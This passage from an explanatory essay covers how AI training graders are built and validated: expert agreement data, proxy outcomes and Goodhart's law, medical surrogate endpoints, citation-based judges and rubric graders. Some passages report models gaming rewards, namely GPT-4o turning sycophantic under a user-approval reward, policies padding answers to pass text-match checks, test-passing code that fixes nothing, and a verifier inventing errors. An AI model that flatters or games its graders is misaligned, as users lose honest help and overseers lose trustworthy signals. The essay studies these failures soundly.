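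But keeping everything has a drawback too. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare the system's proposals with human-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the raters agreed with each other only about half the time, so a real difference in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Another way to raise agreement is to ask a question that experts can answer more consistently. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts in these fields can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is any good, even if they never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

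Each item in the dataset has a position and a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality: how important the point under attack is to the position
- strength: how well the attack succeeds
- correctness: how far the critique's claims are true
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading
- dead weight: how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position
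- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall quality

The 2025 version contains 951 critiques. Cooper rated 946 of them, and five colleagues rated smaller shares as a check.

One item shows how fine the distinctions can be. Its position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique begins in almost the same words but places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. The same three raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

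To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues average the differences across the scales, with extra weight on the overall score. They multiply strength by centrality first, because raters often can't say whether a critique is a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one. On this measure, lower is better:

| Rater compared with Cooper | Critiques in common | Rater's difference | GPT-5's difference |
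|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The human raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5, the best model at the time, but not by a huge margin.

Cooper and colleagues also had four to six people independently rate a test set of 52 critiques, then discuss them for seven or eight hours. They told raters to change a score only because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. On average, each rater's initial scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

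Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. In another, they differed on how compelling they found a thought experiment. In the third, they disagreed about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point.

Some of this improvement may not need discussion. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, which cut the average gap between her ratings and the final scores from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best models' ratings as she did this, but felt they added little. A second reading is much easier to arrange than a meeting of six experts, so a builder should probably try it first.

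The raters were colleagues working from a detailed rubric that some of them had written, which helps explain their good agreement but also means that outsiders might agree less. A verifier that judges critiques well may also still fail to identify the right conclusion. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments better leads to better conclusions, which is plausible but can't be tested with their ratings.

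The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests and reports that the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA. Epoch AI describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, with an estimated ceiling of about 85. By reasoning similar to the calculation for pairs, if each rating is the truth plus independent noise, a perfect judge's correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters, so a ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to two raters correlating at about 0.72. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up that uses LMCA, reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to judge this kind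 of reasoning.

### Medical answers and professional work

HealthBench's rubrics divide a judgement into small parts, so physicians only decide whether a response meets one stated criterion. OpenAI compared its automated grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on this task using macro F1, which, like kappa, gives little credit for always returning the more common verdict. The grader scored about 0.71 and beat the average physician in five of the seven themes.

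This doesn't show that the grader judges medical answers as well as a physician does. Two physicians can agree that a response advises stopping a medication and still disagree about whether it should. HealthBench apparently contains a disagreement of this kind, since one criterion rewarded that advice and another penalised it. A rubric moves some of the disagreement from marking responses to writing the criteria, where agreement figures don't measure it.

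In GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, graders judge whole pieces of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare deliverables from their own occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs, without knowing which came from a model. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

Differences in agreement rates understate differences in accuracy, so the gap in accuracy here is probably larger than five points. Under the simple model for pairs, 71% agreement between experts implies that each is right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. These estimates are rough because GDPval's graders can also declare a tie.

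### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes, some are different predictions, and some are different values. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in TASTE and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. Their categories fit these three fairly well:

| Cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work | 32% | Rereading, discussion or clearer writing |
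| Different predictions, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Running the project |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Unclear fit to the question, and everything else | 24% | Varies |

The shares are approximate, since a language model did the sorting, and the categories overlap. How important a project seems to a researcher depends partly on what they expect future AI systems to do.

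Disagreements caused by misreading are noise, and removing them improves the labels. Disagreements that come from different predictions are more informative. If two experienced researchers expect opposite results from an experiment, the right label before anyone runs it may be "uncertain", and persuading one of them to give way would hide that. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle a disagreement about values, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give novelty relative to feasibility and write that into the standard.

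In the critique dataset, by contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that most large initial disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. When raters disagreed on correctness, they had often just misjudged what proportion of the claims were true. Judging a critique requires much less forecasting than judging a research plan, which is probably a large part of why discussion resolved so much more of the disagreement.

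### Averaging ratings or keeping them apart

The usual response to disagreement is to collect several ratings and take the average or the majority. This works well for independent mistakes but doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share. If three raters make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right 62% of the time, the majority reaches only 68%, so combining ratings helps less when the raters' judgement is weak.

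To compare averaging with discussion, Baig and colleagues took strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with the partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds information that the individual scores lack. That makes sense, because a researcher who misread a proposal can correct the error once a partner points it out, whereas averaging only dilutes it. But the averaged figure is based on 44 comparisons, so discussion's 11-point advantage over averaging could easily be due to chance.

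Averaging can also give a bad result when raters want different things. Suppose one physician values brevity and another thoroughness. The first gives a short reply 5 and a long reply 1, the second does the reverse, and both give a medium reply 3.5. The medium reply has the highest average although neither physician would choose it, and a policy trained on the average would learn to write it. That reply may be a reasonable compromise, but it could also be too long for one kind of patient and too vague for another.

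*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that individual ratings should be kept because several assessments of one argument can be valid at the same time, and a single aggregated label can erase a reasonable minority view. It also argues that separate ratings let a model serve different audiences and remain useful longer as societies change, since a minority view may later become the majority view.

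Existing data makes this difficult. Their review covers 103 datasets of argument quality, and only 24 include individual ratings. For 45, the creators don't say who the raters were. For three, the creators excluded raters who disagreed with their colleagues, which raises the measured agreement without making the arguments easier to judge.

The review and Cooper and colleagues mostly describe different tasks, so the review's view that argument quality is inherently subjective conflicts less with Cooper's results than it seems to. Many of the datasets in the review measure how persuasive an argument is, which depends on the audience. Cooper's team asked whether a critique refutes a position, and a good answer to that shouldn't depend much on the reader.

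The perspectivist case for preserving disagreement is strongest when raters differ in values and weakest when a rater has misread the text. It therefore makes sense to let raters correct their mistakes before treating any remaining disagreement as a difference of opinion. The critique dataset makes this possible because it records ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the announcement of its first release.

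Training still needs one score for each output, so someone eventually has to combine the ratings. Only a builder who has kept the separate ratings, not just their averages, can choose the weights openly and check whether different weights would change which outputs the verifier scores higher.

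## Outcome measures that stand in for quality

A builder can judge work by a proxy outcome, a measurable later event that stands in for quality, such as a citation to a paper or a project's decision to merge a code change. Experts don't have to rate the work, and large records of such events often exist already. However, outcomes arrive late, depend partly on luck, and may reflect something other than quality. A good paper can go unread because a similar one came out a week earlier, and papers that refute a bad one can add to its citation count.

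A proxy outcome should pass four tests before anyone treats it as ground truth:

1. Correlation: better work tends to get better outcomes.
2. Delay: the outcome arrives soon enough to be useful.
3. Confounding: the correlation doesn't come from some other cause, such as an author's fame.
4. Optimisation: the correlation survives when someone tries hard to raise the outcome.

Past records can establish how long an outcome takes to appear, and they help a great deal in judging how well it correlates with quality and what confounds it. They are much less useful for predicting whether the outcome will still track quality under optimisation, because the people in those records weren't trying nearly as hard to raise it as a training algorithm would.

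### How optimisation breaks a correlation

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a paper's measured outcome is its quality plus luck, M = G + ξ, where G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A paper with M = 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, because on average half of that score is luck. Choosing the paper with the highest M is still the best policy, even though its score overstates its expected quality.

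The problem gets worse if extreme luck is common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when the error is normally distributed. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M, because the very highest scores are almost all luck while moderately high ones still partly reflect quality. This could matter for citations, since a few papers receive an enormous share of them.

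Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that underestimates wind speeds higher than those it was designed for, so the usual relationship between measured wind and damage breaks down in a severe storm.

Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality, but a model rewarded for length can pad its answers without adding information.

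Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with different goals. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the best-developed theory of proxy outcomes, which it calls surrogate endpoints. A trial that counts deaths may have to follow many patients for years. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that researchers therefore measure things like tumour size or cholesterol instead. For a surrogate to work, a treatment's effect on it must reliably predict the treatment's effect on the outcome patients care about, which is a stronger requirement than correlation.

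After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients in whom one of three drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

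The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. In the final figures, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the study continued with the third drug, moricizine, under a revised protocol. A verifier that scored treatments by how well they suppressed extra beats would have rated encainide and flecainide highly, even though they more than doubled the death rate.

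The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion in 1989 that rules out such surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review it and the methods that followed. In Prentice's definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If S is the surrogate, T the true outcome and Z the treatment, the main conditions are roughly that S predicts T and that

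P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The equation means that among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they received. For this to hold in CAST, patients with the same number of extra beats would have had to die at the same rate whether or not they took the drug. If they had, and if fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in some other way.

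The criterion can be applied to training by letting S be the proxy score, T the real quality of an output, and Z whether the output comes from before or after training on the proxy. It then requires outputs with the same score to be equally good on average, whether they come from before or after training. A builder can check this by pairing old and new outputs with the same score and asking experts to compare them without knowing which is which. If the experts usually prefer the old outputs, part of the increase in score doesn't reflect better quality.

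Few surrogates meet the criterion in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect. Researchers also sometimes use a test that is too easy to pass. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, requires, among other conditions, that the treatment's effect on the true outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small trial can meet that condition just because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

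Later methods pool many trials and measure two correlations. The individual-level correlation shows whether patients who do better on the surrogate also have better outcomes, and the trial-level correlation shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Britain's National Institute of Health and Care Excellence, in guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor, warns against relying only on the individual-level correlation, particularly when it comes from a single trial. Statisticians can also estimate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement in the true outcome.

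Studies of AI verifiers mostly report the individual-level figure, which is how often the verifier picks the better of two existing outputs. The trial-level question is whether the training runs that raise the proxy most also raise quality most. Answering it is much more expensive because it requires several training runs and an independent measure of quality.

### Forecasts

Forecasting passes the correlation test almost by definition, because the outcome is the thing being predicted. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening:

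| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. When the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% therefore has the best expected score, but an overconfident forecast of 90% scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The accurate forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions like this one.

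Luck can also cause a good outcome measure to train a model in the wrong direction if the algorithm discards the size of the errors. This can happen with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at one prompt. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, one attempt forecasts 70% and another 90%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the higher-scoring attempt always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The 90% forecast gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training would make the model overconfident. Without the division, its average is −0.02 and training pushes in the right direction.

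Developers can avoid waiting for events by training on questions that have already resolved. But the model mustn't know the answers, so the questions should resolve after its training data ends, and any documents it can search should predate the forecast. That leaves a fairly short window of usable questions. Many of them will share causes, since a single election can decide dozens, so a thousand questions may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones would. This method also can't train a model directly on questions that take 20 years to resolve.

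### Citations and scientific taste

Citations are slower and noisier than resolved forecasts, but they exist for millions of papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a model to judge research. Its dataset contains 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The model saw the title and abstract of each paper and earned a reward of 1 for picking the more cited one.

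Tong and colleagues' best judge, which started from a 30-billion-parameter open model, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. This explains how one small model could start at 5.3%. Some of its rise to 61.9% probably comes from losing a preference for one position rather than from learning taste.

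They did a good job of testing for confounding. Training still improved the two newest models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on 541 pairs matched by author, institution and period, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Famous authors and fashionable topics therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The judge also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, although those papers had little time to collect citations.

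It is harder to tell whether citations track good research. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total citations, so the two correlate perfectly by definition. The most useful evidence is that the 30-billion-parameter judge also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores. But reviewers and citing authors can share biases, and both may undervalue work whose importance becomes clear only later.

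The paper then used the judge to train a second model. This model proposed several follow-up ideas for each paper, a smaller version of the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. The larger of two models trained this way beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a majority vote of three language models. When an untrained judge supplied the reward, the win rate was 73.0%, so most of the gain over 50% didn't depend on training the judge on citations.

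Nobody carried out the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether the correlation still held after optimisation. A model can win by writing a more attractive abstract about the same research, and language models comparing abstracts might reward that too. Carrying out a random sample of ideas from before and after training would be a much better test, though slow.

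Citations also average over researchers with different preferences. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to make 15 pairwise comparisons each and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pairs. Their system scores every proposal on six shared criteria, such as novelty and generality, and learns how each researcher weighs them, using a signal aggregated across the field only as a starting point.

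Fan and colleagues also address the delay in outcomes. One model scores a proposal using only information available when it was written. A second model, given the later outcomes, analyzes the first model's errors and rewrites the scoring rubric. For example, it might find that the first model gave high novelty scores for unsupported claims of novelty, and add a requirement for evidence. The system rejects revisions that leak later information and keeps only those that improve scoring on other proposals. Late outcomes thus improve a verifier that can score new proposals immediately, as long as the lessons from old proposals still apply.

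### Merged code

A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into the main version. Their decision is a closer measure of usefulness than whether the change passes tests, because maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the project.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had originally merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions.

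METR uses that 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, test scores were still 24.2 points higher on average than maintainer scores, and about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

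METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from 47 human solutions, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 80%. METR's unadjusted gap of 34.9 points implies that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. With a baseline of 55% to 80%, the adjusted gap would be roughly 16 to 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

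METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that fails the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one exception. OpenAI's later audit found many overly narrow tests, so the assumption may be somewhat unfair to the models. OpenAI says these tests are narrow because developers wrote them to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with maintainers, rather than to define every acceptable solution.

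The study provides weaker evidence about how the gap is changing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were state of the art when released. Several generations of models have since overtaken the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

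Merging is also an imperfect proxy for quality. A third of the human solutions failed their second review, so the decision depends partly on who reviews the code and when. A merge also doesn't show that the code will still work a year later. METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, so its data consists of realistic expert judgements rather than actual merges. A company that trained on actual merges would have more data, and from real decisions, but its model might learn to write small, uncontroversial changes that maintainers approve quickly.

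### User approval

User approval arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing to collect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

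People tend to like answers that help them, so approval is usually a sign of quality. But a person can also like an answer because it praises a bad plan, and may not discover the problem for months, if ever. Rewarding approval therefore encourages a model to flatter as well as help, and flattery may be easier to learn.

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. That trial couldn't catch the problem reliably, because it measured roughly what the reward measured. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the model anyway. A check on a proxy is most useful when its errors are independent of the proxy's, so the experts' impressions were more useful here than a second measure of what users liked.

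### Scientific theories

Outcome measures can mislead even in science, where experiments eventually show which theories are right. In antiquity, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see any shift, which counted against his theory. Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838, about two thousand years later.

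Accuracy would not have been a good substitute. Copernicus's Sun-centred model, published in 1543, was not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had refined over many centuries. Copernicus insisted on circular motion, so he needed extra circles to match the observations. A verifier that scored theories by their fit to the data of 1543 would not have given his a clearly higher score.

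Scoring the method of reasoning doesn't work either. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit was also turning 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. When astronomers proposed Vulcan, a reviewer would have had no obvious way to tell that the inference that had worked for Neptune would fail for Mercury.

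These examples are a strong argument against training an AI on whether its theories turn out to be right. They are weaker evidence that no useful signal arrives sooner, because astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838. Copernicus's model explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which Ptolemy had to build in separately. It also implied that Venus should show phases like the Moon's, and Galileo saw them in 1610. Kepler then replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained both the planets' orbits and falling objects on Earth with one law.

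Some signs of a theory's quality appeared much faster. Astronomers confirmed Le Verrier's prediction in the year he made it, and Einstein's theory matched Mercury's motion at once, without adjustment. A verifier could reward a theory for making new predictions that come true, explaining old anomalies without special additions, and bringing separate phenomena under one law.

These measures are still proxies for quality, and each can mislead. Tycho Brahe's model, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, predicted the phases of Venus just as the Copernican model did. A language model rewarded for explaining anomalies could invent a hidden planet for each one. New predictions are harder to fake because a theory's author can't fit the theory to data that doesn't exist yet. It is hard to test a language model this way on past discoveries because its training data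 already includes the results.

Even a good short-term score can be wrong about a particular theory for a long time. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of the elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5, and more careful measurement gave 35.46, which looked even worse for his theory. Nearly a century later, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, each with a weight close to a whole number. Prout's idea survived because a few chemists kept pursuing it despite the evidence. If a training signal pushed every copy of a model towards the theory that currently scores best, ideas like his would probably disappear. Some researchers, human or artificial, should therefore have reasons to ignore the score.

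## Turning expert judgement into an automated grader

Experts can't score every output in a training run. One fairly small experiment described below, which trained a model with 4 billion parameters, needed scores for about 512,000 answers. Builders therefore have experts judge a much smaller sample, or write down what a good output contains, and then build an automated grader to apply the same standard to everything else. The usual sequence is:

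1. Collect outputs of varied quality, from several models and preferably from human experts too. Some should be about as good as the policy will be late in training, when the grader will have to rank similar attempts by one model.
2. Have experts rate the outputs, with enough overlap to measure how often they agree. Set aside some of the tasks for testing, with all their outputs, so that the grader hasn't already seen other answers to the same question.
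3. Write the standard down as a reference answer or a rubric, or train a model on the ratings so that it learns the standard from examples.
4. Build the judge, which means choosing a model, deciding what it sees and writing its instructions.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the ratings set aside for testing.
6. Test the judge on outputs that somebody has written to fool it, such as a fluent reply to a patient with one wrong dose.
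7. As the policy changes, have experts rate a fresh sample of its outputs, especially those the judge scored highest, and revise the judge.

The judge still needs checking after it matches the held-out ratings. Scale Labs (2026) warns that in training with rubrics, the judge's scores can keep rising while true quality falls.

The main designs differ in where the standard comes from and in how much the judge has to work out for itself.

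### Comparing answers with a reference

In the simplest design, a language model reads the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, then decides whether the two answers match. The model doesn't have to solve the problem itself, which helps because language models struggle to grade answers to questions they can't answer. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* calls this weakness capability bias.

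*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code. In the 2025 preprint, Su and colleagues took multiple-choice university exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics and removed the wrong options, leaving a question and an expert's answer. Only 45.4% of such questions have a single numerical answer that a simple script can check.

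Their judge outputs a single token, and the reward can be the probability it assigns to "correct". If the judge assigns a 70% probability that an answer matches the reference, the answer earns 0.7 instead of the 1 it would get from a yes/no verdict. To make judging take less compute, they used a 72-billion-parameter model to judge answers during a preliminary training run, then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 of its verdicts, with experts contributing only the reference answers.

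One experiment compared yes/no verdicts from the small judge with a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference text. The policy initially scored 15.0% on the exam questions.

| Training questions | Accuracy with the text rule | Accuracy with the 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

With the text rule, more training removed nearly all of the initial gain, possibly because the policy learned to include more text in its answers, which makes a match with the reference more likely whether or not the answer is right. Using the judge's probability as the reward instead of a yes/no verdict helped with one training algorithm (31.2% against 27.3%) but not with another (29.0% against 29.1%).

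The comparison with the text rule is better evidence for the judge than the result emphasised in the 2026 abstract, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy beat a general model ten times its size by 8.6%. The larger model had no training on these exams, and in the preprint, fine-tuning the small model directly on the reference answers was enough to beat it, by 23.1% to 22.6%.

The preprint also used the 72-billion-parameter model to mark the final test, so any mistakes the small judge had learned from it would count as successes. The larger model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with kappas above 0.86, but two language models can make the same mistake. The 2026 version also claims high agreement with human evaluators, which is more reassuring.

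### Using the policy's own probabilities

When a reference answer exists, training may not need a separate judge at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree. The policy reads a question x and writes some reasoning z. VeriFree then discards the policy's own answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place, and calculates how likely the policy was to write it:

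R(z) = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose some reasoning leads the policy to the right answer 30% of the time. An ordinary verifier would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write. The averages are exactly equal only if a single string of text counts as correct.

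Each update makes reasoning with a high reward more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Without this weighting, the update would train the policy to write the right answer even after bad reasoning, such as writing 6 apples after an argument for 7. Under VeriFree the reward for that reasoning is close to zero, so the update is tiny.

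Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a trained verifier on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject categories. The largest model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier, the middle one scored 63.5% and 63.0%, and the smallest scored 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree therefore did about as well without keeping a second model in memory.

However, VeriFree needs a short reference answer with little room for rewording. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the policy to write "1.6" gets too little reward. Zhou and colleagues trained only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer gets 0.53 and a 100-token answer gets about 0.00003. A good legal memo can take many forms, and the policy would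 almost never write the reference word for word. Like an answer key, VeriFree also doesn't help with users' new questions.

### Rubrics that draw on the surrounding material

Reference answers don't suit open-ended work, and a rubric that a model writes from the question alone can miss the context the work has to fit into. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for programming by having an agent explore the project before it writes the rubric. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can search files, read code and run commands, but can't see the hidden tests or the original fix.

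It then writes criteria under four headings: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether they avoid cheating (by weakening tests, for example), and whether the code should run properly. Another model, GPT-5, marks each criterion as met or unmet without running any code. It receives the issue, the rubric and the final code change, but not the solver's commentary.

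The researchers had two small models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then used several methods to choose one attempt per problem. The table shows how often the chosen attempt passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
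| Similarity to the agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by the agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-Coder, perfect selection would score 26 points higher than random selection. The rubric gained 14.6 points, but GPT-5 gained 10.6 judging without one, so most of the benefit came from the strong judge. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that rubrics written without access to the project scored 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 lower for Qwen3-Coder. The resulting score for Qwen3-32B was 36.6%, slightly below GPT-5's direct judgement, so there the rubric improved on direct judgement only because the agent had looked at the code.

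The rubric scores also separate good attempts from bad ones fairly well. For Qwen3-32B their ROC-AUC is 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen attempt that passes the tests outscores a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time. But the rubric fell almost 11 points short of a perfect choice for that model. Choosing the best of many attempts requires much more accuracy than comparing two. If only one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct, and each of the 15 wrong ones has an 11.4% chance of outscoring it, then on average 1.7 wrong attempts will rank above the right one.

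Sometimes the rubric gave a low score to an attempt that passed the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the criteria that these attempts failed. It classed 54% as useful, because they pointed to problems such as an unfixed root cause, and 46% as faulty, for reasons such as insisting on one particular fix. Human reviewers would have been a better check, since GPT-5 had also graded the attempts.

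The experiment also used a stronger model to write rubrics for weaker ones. A developer training its best model has no stronger model to do this, so the rubrics might help less.

### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader can give the right score for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek faced this problem with DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model it released in November 2025. Its verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek trained the verifier to match experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof 0 while inventing the errors it listed.

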